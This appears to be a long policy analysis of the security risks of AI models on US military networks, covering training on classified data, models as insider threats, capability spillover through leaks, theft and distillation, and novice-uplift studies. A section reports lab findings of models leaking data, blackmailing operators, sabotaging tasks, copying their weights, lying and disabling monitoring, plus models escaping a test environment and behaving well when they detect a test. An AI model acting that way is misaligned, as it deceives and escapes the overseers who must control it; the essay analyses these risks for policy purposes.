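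A model that reads a document to answer a question doesn't retain the text after the conversation ends, although the system may keep a record. Training on a document, however, changes the model's weights, which affect all its later answers. The model may then repeat fragments of what it learned, especially names or phrases that appeared many times. The weights don't preserve a file's list of who may open it. The only reliable way to remove a report afterwards is to train the model again without it.

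Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, says in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) that "compartmentalization goes out the window" if every analyst's AI assistant is trained on all the agency's files. In his example, an analyst who works on Iraq should not see reports from secret sources on Chinese military technology, but she could ask the assistant for the real names of the agency's informants in Asia.

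The agency could train the model to refuse such questions. That would stop people who ask idly, but FitzGerald and colleagues found that models refuse reworded questions less often. A curious analyst with a clearance and plenty of time would find a wording that worked.

The usual alternative is to leave the secrets out of the model's training and look them up when needed. Software searches the documents that the analyst has permission to read and passes the relevant passages to a commercial model running on secure servers. The model uses them to write its answer, and many of these systems then erase the exchange. If the Iraq analyst asks about China, the model can't reveal secret reports about China, because the software can't find them in her documents and the model was never trained on them.

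Raymond's company, Unstructured, prepares documents for these libraries, so he has a commercial reason to warn against training, but he is right about the weights. However, looking things up protects a secret only if the permissions on the library are correct, and large organisations have many folders that too many people can open. The model can also still combine harmless passages into a secret one.

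Relying on lookup also reduces quality. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, called the choice "kind of a Catch-22", because a model that has seen too little cannot do its job. Some skills are hard to gain through lookup. A model can look up the dimensions of a missile launcher, but it learns to spot one under a net by seeing many examples. The official said the Department would first test training on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images, which suggests that one aim is to teach models to interpret pictures.

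Under the reported plan, a copy of the company's model would go into an accredited data centre, and the classified training would happen only there. The Department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. This should protect the public products well, because the copy trained on classified data would never go back to the company's ordinary servers.

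It helps less with Raymond's analyst, who is already inside. To protect one compartment from another, the Department would have to limit each trained copy to people cleared for everything it was trained on, or train a separate copy for each compartment. Separate copies would be safer, but the Department would have to pay for many versions of an expensive model and repeat the work whenever a better one came out. The published accounts do not cover how the Department would choose.

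Companies have probably already trained models on less sensitive material. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic announcement as evidence that companies reportedly used Department data for fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model. The paper does not suggest that the data was classified.

### The model as an insider

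The memorandum by Pistillo and colleagues, published in June 2026, is mainly about the possibility that the model itself might misuse its access. Three of the four authors work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and the fourth is at the AI Policy Network. Apollo would probably gain work if the government followed the memorandum's advice.

The argument that an AI model could be an insider threat starts from the government's own definition, reduced to two parts. An insider has authorised access to information, networks, people or other important resources, and takes actions that can damage national security, "either intentionally or unintentionally", so a careless employee counts. A model on a classified network has the access, and the rest of the argument is that it could also take such actions.

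For this they rely largely on laboratory tests, in which researchers gave models a goal, some tools and an opportunity to misbehave. In some of those tests, models:

- secretly reported information to outsiders, which with classified material would be a leak;
- blackmailed the people who ran them;
- sabotaged the task or system they were working on;
- tried to copy their own weights elsewhere.

In other tests, models secretly gave themselves access to restricted tools, lied about what they had done or tried to switch off the monitoring. This would make any of the other behaviours harder to catch. Pistillo and colleagues add that models also make plain mistakes, which can leak information even when the model has no hidden goal.

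Researchers often design such tests to provoke bad behaviour. The memorandum acknowledges this and says that misbehaviour in "controlled adversarial environments" does not necessarily mean that models will behave the same way in use. A blackmail test can give a model both a threatening situation and an embarrassing email, a combination that would be rare in a logistics office. A month after the memorandum, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into a real company's systems. That incident slightly weakens the caveat, although the models were running with reduced refusals.

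The gap that Pistillo and colleagues find in the rules is easier to establish. Most federal policies on insider risk refer to "a person" or to "personnel", because they were written with only humans in mind. The government checks a new employee's background, keeps vetting them for as long as they hold a clearance, and monitors what they do on classified networks. It is unclear whether any of these requirements cover a model with similar access. The memorandum suggests that models may therefore pose a higher risk than people, but that also depends on how often models misbehave in real work, which nobody has measured publicly.

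The gap is also smaller in practice than in written policy, because neither the Department's tests of Claude nor the program that scored requests to it depended on insider-risk policy. But that program judged users' requests, while Pistillo and colleagues want the model's own conduct monitored.

The paper recommends that agencies test each model adversarially in the setting where it will be used, with the same tools and access. Agencies should also monitor models continuously in use, and report and block harmful actions promptly. They should add controls that prevent harm even if a model gets past both the tests and the monitoring, such as allowing an agent to draft messages but not send them. The paper also recommends that agencies define in advance which behaviour would lead them to revoke a model's access, as they do for people.

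All three would be sensible even if no model ever had a hidden goal, because they would also catch ordinary errors and agents that follow a stranger's instructions. But they would take time, and Hegseth has been trying to shorten testing. Continuous monitoring also needs staff and computing power, which are already scarce on classified networks.

The paper's boldest claim is that the insider risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. This is true of the damage, since a leaked list of informants is equally deadly whether a person or a model leaked it. An investigator looking at a server log may also be unable to tell at first whether an employee or an agent copied the file. But the paper's conclusion also applies the phrase to the models themselves, which is too strong.

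Unlike an employee, a model cannot be bribed or coerced through threats to family, and it cannot carry papers home. The Department can run the same test on a model 10,000 times, record everything it does and switch it off without a hearing. But a disloyal employee is one person among three million, while a flaw in a widely used model is present in every office that uses it, and a bad update could reach all of them on the same day. A model may also behave well in a test because it has detected that it is being tested. Employees do this too, but an employer has years to get to know them.

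How much a model could do also depends on what it is connected to. A model that only answers questions in a chat window has a great deal of information but almost no way to act on it without a person's help. The insider comparison fits agents with tools much better. Even so, the paper's recommendations, such as repeated testing and technical controls, are mostly ways to manage software rather than people.

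Human insiders can also use the models. In a Defense One essay, Eoyang imagines a disgruntled service member asking an AI how to get around security to sell classified data. A model trained on the Department's network designs could help even a novice find loopholes. But the request would also be evidence. She wants the Department and the companies to build models that detect such patterns as they happen and, in some cases, alert the user's commanders.

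The difficulty is that the software would flag many innocent people. If half a million people each sent five prompts a day and the software wrongly flagged one prompt in 10,000, investigators would receive 250 false alarms a day. Many would come from security staff, whose job is to ask how someone might steal the Department's data.

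## By what routes could military capabilities reach a wider population?

Military capabilities could spread inside the Department when a model lets people do work that used to need a specialist. They could also spread outward if staff leave or sell what they have, outsiders steal it, suppliers sell military features to other customers, or rivals train their own models to imitate American ones. The best-documented outward cases involve hacking tools that were not AI models. Some critics think capabilities spread mainly from the commercial market rather than from the military, because ordinary commercial models already help any paying customer with intelligence and targeting.

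### Which capabilities

*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) lists cyber operations, targeting, faster decisions, and command and control among the likely military uses of AI. Five abilities matter most for the language models on the Department's networks.

| Capability | What a model can contribute | What the user still needs |
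|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | Summarising many reports and connecting their details | The reports |
| Surveillance and targeting | Describing images; matching records to people and places | Recent images or location data, and a weapon |
| Offensive cyber work | Finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them | A computer and a vulnerable target |
| Operational planning | Drafting orders, schedules and supply plans | Forces to carry out the plan, and facts about them |
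| Knowledge of weapons | Explaining how weapons work and how to disarm them | Parts, materials and practical skill |

Someone without troops gains little from a plan for moving a brigade. Hacking is probably the capability that spreads most easily, because it requires much less besides the model. Attack code is text that runs on an ordinary computer. Weapons knowledge falls in between, because a model can explain how a fuse works, but the user still has to find explosives and handle them safely.

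### Non-specialists doing specialist work

The Department wants some of this spread. The infantry corporal who used GenAI.mil to write his company's operating procedures did a more senior soldier's job, and his superiors were pleased. They could read the result and correct it. The programme works as intended when a person's job calls for the task and someone competent checks the output.

Suppose instead that a supply clerk asks a model to look for weak points in her base's computer network, using only unclassified documents. This helps the network's defenders if they asked her to do it. But if she was merely curious, she now has a list of ways into the base's systems, and the defenders do not know the list exists.

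Specialist training limits how many people have a skill, gives instructors time to notice trainees of bad character, and usually covers when the skill is illegal or dangerous to use. A model can supply much of the technique without any of these safeguards. A novice, such as a clerk who has never planned an operation, is also poorly placed to spot the model's mistakes because she has little judgement of her own to check them against. In *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, describe automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's output over their own judgement, and note that pressure to act quickly can make it worse.

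Military organisation limits the danger, because a clerk who learns how officers plan an air strike still has no aircraft and no authority to send one. The risk is much greater for tasks she can do alone at a computer, though she could ask a public chatbot about many of those at home.

Access tiers are supposed to keep the more sensitive tools from people who do not need them, but they work only if the software enforces them. Toh and Ayoub cite a September 2025 Army memo that found "critical deficiencies" in an AI-enabled battlefield communications system from Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and other contractors. The Army could not control what users saw or did on the system, which left it open to misuse by insiders. The Army says it fixed the problems immediately. The GenAI.mil portal, which the memo did not cover, depends on the same kind of control for far more people.

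### People who leave, and people who sell

Contractors and service members often change jobs, and they take what they have learned with them. For GenAI.mil users, this may include prompts and agent designs. They build agents by describing them in ordinary language, so they could remember a description and type it into a commercial product.

Most such designs would be harmless or useless elsewhere. An agent that sorts requests for helicopter parts is of little use without the Army's requests. But a good method for getting a model to find the weaknesses in a type of radar would be worth much more to a new employer, domestic or foreign. Former staff must still protect classified information, but that duty may not cover a way of working that contains no secrets. The Department also benefits when people move from AI companies into government, so it has little reason to discourage movement in general.

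Deliberate selling is rarer and more harmful. In February 2026 a federal judge sentenced Peter Williams, a former general manager at a US defence contractor, to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Over three years he had stolen eight components of software for breaking into computers and phones. He sold them for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. His employer, which sold this software only to the US government and selected allies, lost $35 million.

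Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* identifies the company as Trenchant, part of the contractor L3Harris, and reports that Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. He was presumably well vetted, and his job gave him access, so he didn't need a clever attack.

His contracts with the broker also included further payments for ongoing support. The buyer apparently needed him to keep the tools working. A capable model could make buyers less dependent on the seller, since it can explain unfamiliar code and adapt it to a new target. Someone with access to one of the restricted cyber models could also use it to produce new attack tools to sell, which would leave less evidence than copying an employer's files.

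Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces the spread of a kit of 23 exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) for breaking into iPhones. Google first found parts of the kit in February 2025, when a surveillance company's customer was using it. That summer, suspected Russian spies planted it on Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on fake finance sites, along with new software that stole from 18 cryptocurrency apps.

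Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) reported that researchers suspected the Coruna kit was built in the US. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) says two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna, and suggests that a Trenchant employee sold it to Russia. This fits the Williams case, but the Justice Department's announcement of his sentence does not mention Coruna, and Google calls the kit's route "unclear".

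Google also noticed that a language model appeared to have written some of the comments in the code the criminals added. If so, a commercial model helped them adapt a spying tool for theft. People who received a leaked capability used to be limited by their own skill, and models weaken that limit.

### Stolen accounts, tools and weights

Outsiders can obtain a restricted model's abilities by gaining access to an account or service that runs it. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), members of a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. They reportedly did so by guessing the model's online location (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, 2026).

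The story came from one anonymous person, but they backed it with screenshots and a live demonstration. The group had kept using Mythos regularly, though not for hacking, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic was investigating and could shut the group out once it found them, because Mythos was a hosted model.

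The clearest precedent for losing a military tool altogether is the theft of hacking software from the National Security Agency (NSA). In mid-2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools that experts widely linked to the agency. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows to take over other computers on a network. The NSA had known about the flaw for more than five years and had kept it secret in order to use it.

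After learning of the theft, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May somebody used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment in bitcoin. WannaCry infected more than 300,000 computers. Many people had still not installed the fix, and hospitals were among the victims, according to Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017). In June other attackers used EternalBlue in the NotPetya attack.

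Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, blamed governments for hoarding such flaws. "Repeatedly, exploits in the hands of governments have leaked into the public domain", he said, according to Silicon UK. He also pointed to CIA hacking secrets published on WikiLeaks. EternalBlue probably first got out by a route other than theft. A Chinese hacking group reportedly had the exploit by March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared, and may have picked it up by watching an American attack.

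Like EternalBlue, a language model is software that a thief can copy perfectly while the owner keeps the original, and the eventual victims may have nothing to do with the government it was stolen from. But EternalBlue was valuable because almost nobody else had it, whereas the models on GenAI.mil are versions of products that anyone can buy.

A thief could also use EternalBlue on an ordinary computer, while running a stolen frontier model takes a large number of specialised chips, which a foreign government could supply much more easily than a criminal gang. But Microsoft could fix the flaw behind EternalBlue with one update, and the tool stopped working on every computer that installed it. No update can protect against a general ability to find flaws. A stolen model keeps that ability, though better models will soon surpass it.

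The flaws a model finds resemble EternalBlue more closely than the model itself does. A list of unpatched flaws that NSA staff had found with Mythos would be small and secret, and a thief could use it immediately without special hardware. The same would be true of the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding. The government should probably guard such findings more tightly than the chat tools that helped produce them.

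Some military models could still become worth stealing. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that commercial training data cannot match decades of classified images and intercepted messages, so models trained on this material will develop separately from public ones. Anyone who stole such a model's weights would get abilities that no public model has, and perhaps fragments of the secret training data. The Department does not appear to have announced any model of this kind.

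### Products that move to other buyers

A company that has built a feature for the military can sell it again at little extra cost, and the government often wants it to. Toh and Ayoub report that the US military has used tools that came out of the Maven programme to identify targets for strikes in Ukraine. A partner can therefore benefit from a system it does not own. In 2025 NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System. This spread was deliberate, but each new buyer adds users, contractors and accounts that the Department does not control.

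Police have also acquired military surveillance methods. In Iraq, US forces used aircraft cameras that recorded a whole city at once, so analysts could trace a car from a bombing back to the house it came from. An Air Force officer who had worked on the technology later founded Persistent Surveillance Systems, which flew similar cameras over Baltimore for the police in 2016 and 2020. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that using the system without a warrant violated the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches.

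Neither example started with a language model, and the cameras took years to reach Baltimore, but software can spread faster. In January 2026 the Department helped launch a $100 million contest for technology that lets commanders direct swarms of drones. Applied Intuition, one of the successful entrants, plans to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken commands into instructions for the drones. The same component could help a fire service search a forest or a police force follow a protest.

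A more worrying route would be the sale of models with relaxed refusals to other customers. If a supplier lets soldiers ask about explosives or break-ins, it may be tempted to offer the same settings to police forces, private security firms and friendly governments. Each sale might be reasonable by itself, but the case for refusing less on GenAI.mil depends on every user having a government login, and each new group of customers would weaken that safeguard.

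Buyers also get a system's faults. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven's image recognition correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 percent in snow, compared with 84 percent for soldiers. Those figures predate the current models, but a police force or small ally that buys a system for its military reputation and cannot test it still risks getting one that performs poorly.

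So far, most features on GenAI.mil have moved from office software to the military, rather than the other way. OpenAI has promised not to train its public models on the portal's data, but its employees could still notice what military users need and build it into the next commercial version.

### Imitation by rivals

A rival can copy much of what a model does without stealing the model, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as a cheap way to pass skills from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student". Companies often distill their own models, but the practice is adversarial when the teacher's owner has not agreed to it. The forum represents leading AI companies, which lose money when competitors copy their models.

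Elbaum argues that distillation threatens the Department because its best systems are built on models that the public can also use. A rival can send questions to the public version and train on the replies without breaking into a military network. Elbaum notes that the leading American model's advantage over the leading Chinese one on the Arena leaderboard fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent in 2026, although the United States has about three-quarters of the world's high-end AI computing power and China has 15 percent. Elbaum concludes that distillation is very likely responsible for much of China's progress, but accepts that its contribution is hard to measure.

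One of the essay's examples understates the cost of copying a model. Elbaum writes that Stanford researchers reproduced a model's abilities for $600, compared with $82,000 to train the original. But the $600 covered only the final step, in which the team used an OpenAI model's answers to teach a Llama model that Meta had already trained.

The evidence that the copying is happening is better. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of running distillation campaigns since at least late 2024. MeriTalk reported that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of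 Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Billions of tokens is a small amount beside the trillions needed to train a frontier model from scratch, so the Chinese companies must still have done most of the basic training themselves. A strong model's answers are probably most valuable near the end of training, when the new model learns to reason through problems and use tools. Distillation could therefore be critical to the companies' success without making their models simple copies.

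A student model doesn't have to inherit the teacher's refusals, because its developers choose which answers to train on and which filters to add. If they also publish the weights, anyone can remove the refusals that remain. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2, a strong downloadable model from Z.AI. It is not publicly known how much distillation contributed to that model. Its availability helped the victims of an attack, but an attacker could have downloaded it just as easily.

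Isolated networks protect the military's own copies, since outsiders cannot query a model on SIPRNet, but anyone with an account can still query the public version of the same model. GenAI.mil probably adds almost nothing to the risk of distillation. A distillation campaign takes a huge number of requests, which would look odd coming from a stolen government account, and a commercial subscription is easier to get. Chinese companies would have been distilling American models even if the portal had never opened.

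Elbaum's main remedy is a period of exclusive military access, in which the government would pay a company to delay a model's public release. Rivals could not query the model during the delay, because only the government and the company would have access to it. But the model would then be much more like EternalBlue, a secret ability that only one side had. Its weights and accounts would be worth more to thieves, and giving it to millions of staff would be riskier than giving them ChatGPT.

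The essay's second proposal avoids this problem. Elbaum wants the Department to keep retraining its models on fresh data from the regions where forces operate, with automatic tests to ensure that no update removes an earlier ability. A rival could copy the public model but would not get that data or the military systems connected to it. The Department's advantage would then depend less on the model itself, which is sensible when anyone can buy a similar one.

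### The case that commercial models are already the problem

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) starts with what civilians can already buy. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, and Whittaker works at the messaging service Signal. The paper deals with intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR), the military work of finding people and things and deciding which to attack.

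Khlaaf and colleagues begin by criticising the policies of the time. Officials worried mainly that AI would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so they tried to regulate models by the computing power used in training, or considered restricting the release of weights. A 2023 executive order, since revoked by President Trump, set its main reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which almost no model then reached. The researchers add that developers can match a large model's abilities with less computing, so the threshold was a poor measure of danger.

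They also think that hiding the weights does not solve the problem, because an attacker who can only ask a model questions may still be able to tell whether a particular record was in its training data, recover some of that data, or train an imitation on the answers.

The central step is that companies train commercial models on ordinary people's personal data, some of it taken from websites and some bought from data brokers. The same data is useful to a spy or a targeting officer. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore describe commercial models as a link between personal data and "automated weapons' target lists". A hostile government could use that link as easily as the Pentagon could.

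Some argue that nobody can reliably remove data from a model after training. Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" particular records, but comparing a model before and after the change can reveal those records.

Military use of commercial models then creates further openings for attack. An adversary could plant false material on websites that companies use for training, or a worker who rates a model's answers could corrupt it on purpose. The Department cannot trace all the data and labour behind a commercial model, as it would expect to for the parts of other critical systems. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to keep both military AI and personal data separate from commercial models. They ask policymakers to:

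1. treat personal information in training data as a national security risk;
2. require developers of military AI to document where every part of a system came from;
3. find out whether the military could build its own models without commercial sources, and whether those would be more accurate and protect secrets better;
4. restrict the flow of citizens' personal data to adversaries, and apply the same restrictions to models trained on it;
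5. stop governments from using models trained on purchased data to get around the need for a warrant.

They admit that purely military models would still make errors and could still leak their training data through their answers.

The argument is strongest on the ability to sort information. Its most concrete example involves two students who connected camera glasses to a commercial face-recognition service and used a language model to work out strangers' names and jobs. The face-recognition service found the person, and the model only read the web pages the service returned. The model's quick reading would have been almost as useful if its training data had contained no personal information.

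A targeting officer needs to know where someone is today, which is information a model trained months ago does not contain. Removing personal data from training would protect people's privacy, but it would do little to stop a government from using a model to search phone records it already has. Limits on the sale of location data would help more, so the fourth proposal, on the flow of data, looks more useful than the first.

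Khlaaf and colleagues also go too far in calling the debate over weights futile. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, one of the studies they cite, recovered only a small part of a model. Imitating a model from its answers takes time and money and produces an inexact copy, while someone who steals the weights gets the whole model at once.

The Gaza examples in *Mind the Gap* are about harm more than spread. The Israeli military used systems called Lavender and Gospel to suggest targets from personal data, but Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that neither was a general-purpose commercial model. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes the more direct claim that Israeli forces in Gaza have also used such models and that the military has tended to field AI systems without enough testing.

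Later writers have mostly taken up the idea of separation. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI openness and safety, repeats the concern about personal data. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes boundaries between civilian and military research, with review boards like those for biosafety. It also warns of a risk to the companies, whose data centres might become lawful targets in a war if they serve both civilians and soldiers. The review *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the view that armed forces must build their own models if they are serious about generative AI.

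Toh and Ayoub, who are more cautious, want Congress to set up a commission to study the risks of mixing commercial and military uses, and whether purely military models would reduce those risks. Such models would be expensive, because the Department would have to pay for something close to a frontier model by itself and replace it every few months to keep up. It is instead trying to give its staff commercial models within 30 days of release.

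## How large could the spillover be?

A search of research papers and news coverage up to early December 2026 found no public study that measures how far military-relevant capabilities have spread from the Department's AI users to other people. The closest work, *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), studies adoption by looking for signs of AI-written text in public documents, such as the Federal Register and the Army journal *Military Review*. This method could show which offices rely on models, but not what anyone learned from one or took to another employer. Outsiders have to use such indirect methods because usage logs and supplier agreements are often available only to insiders or through what the government chooses to report.

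A rough estimate is still possible if we split the question into parts, look for evidence on each, and see which matter most.

### A simple model

The expected harm from one group of users is five numbers multiplied together:

expected harm per year = users × share who attempt misuse × share not stopped × chance of uplift × severity

"Misuse" here means deliberately using a model to do serious harm or to help someone else do it. The chance of uplift is the chance that the government's version gave the person something they could not have got elsewhere. Severity is the damage from one case, measured in any consistent unit.

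The table compares GenAI.mil with a hypothetical restricted model. The total of 1.7 million users comes from Kelley and others, who reported it in the summer, and every other figure is invented.

| Input | GenAI.mil | Restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,700,000 | 5,000 |
| Share who attempt misuse in a year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Share not stopped | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of uplift | 2% | 50% |
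| Harmful cases a year | 0.17 | 0.0125 |
| Severity of each case | 1 | 100 |
| Expected harm a year | 0.17 | 1.25 |

On these numbers, the portal produces a harmful case about once every six years, and the restricted model about once every 80 years. But the restricted model's expected harm is about seven times the portal's, even though it has only one user for every 340 on the portal.

The attempt rate and the share not stopped are the same in both columns, so they cancel out. Better data on insiders would change both risk estimates but not which is larger, unless the two groups behave differently. The restricted model is the greater risk if a case involving it is more than about 14 times as severe as a case on the portal.

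Doubling any input doubles the estimate, so the most uncertain inputs matter most. The user count is probably right to within a factor of two or three. The share not stopped cannot exceed 100 percent, so raising it can at most double the estimate. The attempt rate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The chance of uplift might be almost zero or well above a half, and severity could vary more than a thousandfold, from a bungled break-in to a stolen tool that spreads around the world.

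If all 1.7 million portal users had the powerful, restricted version, the model's expected number of cases would rise from 0.0125 to 4.25 a year.

The formula leaves out spillover from accidents and from staff who innocently learn a skill and take it to another job. It also treats the inputs as independent, but the people best able to avoid monitoring are probably also the ones who could get the most out of a model, which would make the true figure higher.

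### How many insiders would try?

Three cases show what a single insider can leak. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents to WikiLeaks. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, passed a huge collection of its files to journalists in 2013. Jack Teixeira, a young technician in the Air National Guard, posted classified intelligence in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. None was senior, but all three had clearances and legitimate access to the networks they took material from.

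The best public source for a rate is the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which studies insiders for the Department. Its report *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) identified 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences, including Manning and Snowden. Sixty-seven of them began between 1990 and 2015, or about 2.6 a year.

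About 4.25 million people held clearances in 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*. That gives roughly 0.6 known offenders per million cleared people a year. The cleared population peaked at 5.1 million in 2013 and was 4.2 million in 2019, though ClearanceJobs (2021) reported that only 2.9 million of the 2019 group had access to classified information. The rate stays between 0.5 and 0.9 per million whichever of these counts is used. It is approximate because some of Herbig's offenders had no clearance.

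The invented attempt rate of 1 in 100,000 is 10 per million, about 16 times the known rate. It might still be too low, because the known rate leaves out offenders who were never caught.

*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), a later PERSEREC study, examined 83 people convicted of removing Department material, all arrested after November 1985. (It grew out of the same espionage project, so the two studies share many cases and do not confirm each other.) Of the 79 offenders whose activity could be dated, 47 had carried on for more than two years before their arrest, and 11 for more than ten. A count that ends in 2015 will therefore miss many people who had already begun by then.

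In 32 of the 83 cases, somebody noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those somebody reported it. Twenty-one offenders had told someone outside the scheme what they were doing. Software would not necessarily have caught more, since most offenders whose methods are public carried material out of the building. Ten memorised the information instead of taking anything physical. A GenAI.mil user could memorise a useful answer in the same way.

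Herbig found that three-quarters of the offenders since 1990 had passed information before the authorities intervened. The data omit undetected offenders, who would raise that share, and people whose managers quietly removed their access before they did anything criminal, who would lower it. The invented 50 percent for the share not stopped is therefore a little low, which favors the Department, but it cannot be very far off.

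Official figures on lesser breaches are much larger. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that the agency overseeing cleared contractors documented more than 800 security violations at their facilities in the 2025 financial year. Most were presumably due to carelessness, so they are little help in estimating how many people would misuse an AI model on purpose. But they do show that the model above covers only the rarest kind of insider.

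All this evidence concerns people who gave away information. Only one well-known case involves a serving soldier who used an AI model to plan violence. On New Year's Day 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a decorated Army Green Beret, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel after shooting himself. Police said he had used ChatGPT in his planning, and Fortune (2025) reported that he asked it about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already public on the internet, along with warnings (CBS News, *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*).

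In the model's terms, Livelsberger attempted misuse and nobody stopped him, but the uplift was close to zero if OpenAI is right. He used the public product, almost a year before GenAI.mil opened. A soldier planning something similar today would have good reason to use a public product too, because GenAI.mil records what each user types. The attempt rate on GenAI.mil is therefore probably lower than the rate among the same people at home.

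Access to a better model may not make more people want to do harm. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which examines how fighting skills pass from wars to armed groups, separates the number of attempts from their success and severity. It predicts that the transfer of capabilities will raise the success rate but not the number of attempts, since a new tool "improves execution, not underlying motivation". That is plausible for a committed spy, but less certain for someone who is curious and bored and gives up at the first difficulty.

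With the known rate, three-quarters of attempts not stopped and the same invented 2 percent chance of uplift, the formula gives one harmful case on the portal about every 65 years. If ten people try for every one that investigators find, the result is back to one every six or seven years.

### What models add for novices

Researchers have studied the chance of uplift more than any other input, in experiments that give some people a model and others only the internet.

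The research institute RAND conducted the largest recent trial in cyber work, for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people with different levels of skill, none of them expert attackers, tried to complete three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Each attack was a chain of tasks. Half of the participants had access to leading chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

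The models made little measurable difference to whether people finished. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI than without it among novices, and 5 points higher among more technical participants, but the estimates were generally too uncertain to rule out chance. Hardly anybody finished the harder chains with or without help. Novices gained most on the first few questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and they think it came partly from skills and partly from motivation to keep going. If so, access to a model may lead some people who are merely curious to make a real attempt, and the attempt rate depends slightly on the tool.

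The result was out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (June 2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running models that anyone could buy in April 2026. The prompts contained no real cyber knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck. Participants in the original trial had eight hours; the agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

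The first of the two RAND studies tested whether a chatbot helps a person, and the second tested whether an agent needs the person's skill at all. The second study is more worrying for spillover, because much of the protection in the first trial came from people's own limits. But nobody was watching the network or trying to throw the intruder out, so the tests do not show that a novice could get into a defended military system.

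AISI tracks the trend by estimating how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that a model can complete. Under its testing limits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of these tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its November 2025 estimate of 8 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the newer rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year, so any uplift figure more than a few months old is likely to be too low.

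Progress has been slower in hands-on laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together imitate building a virus. One group had only the internet, and the other also had frontier models with their safety classifiers turned off.

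Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The model group got further on average, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. The estimated benefit across all the tasks was about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have helped modestly or not at all. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate effect, but its results make a very large one unlikely for models of that date.

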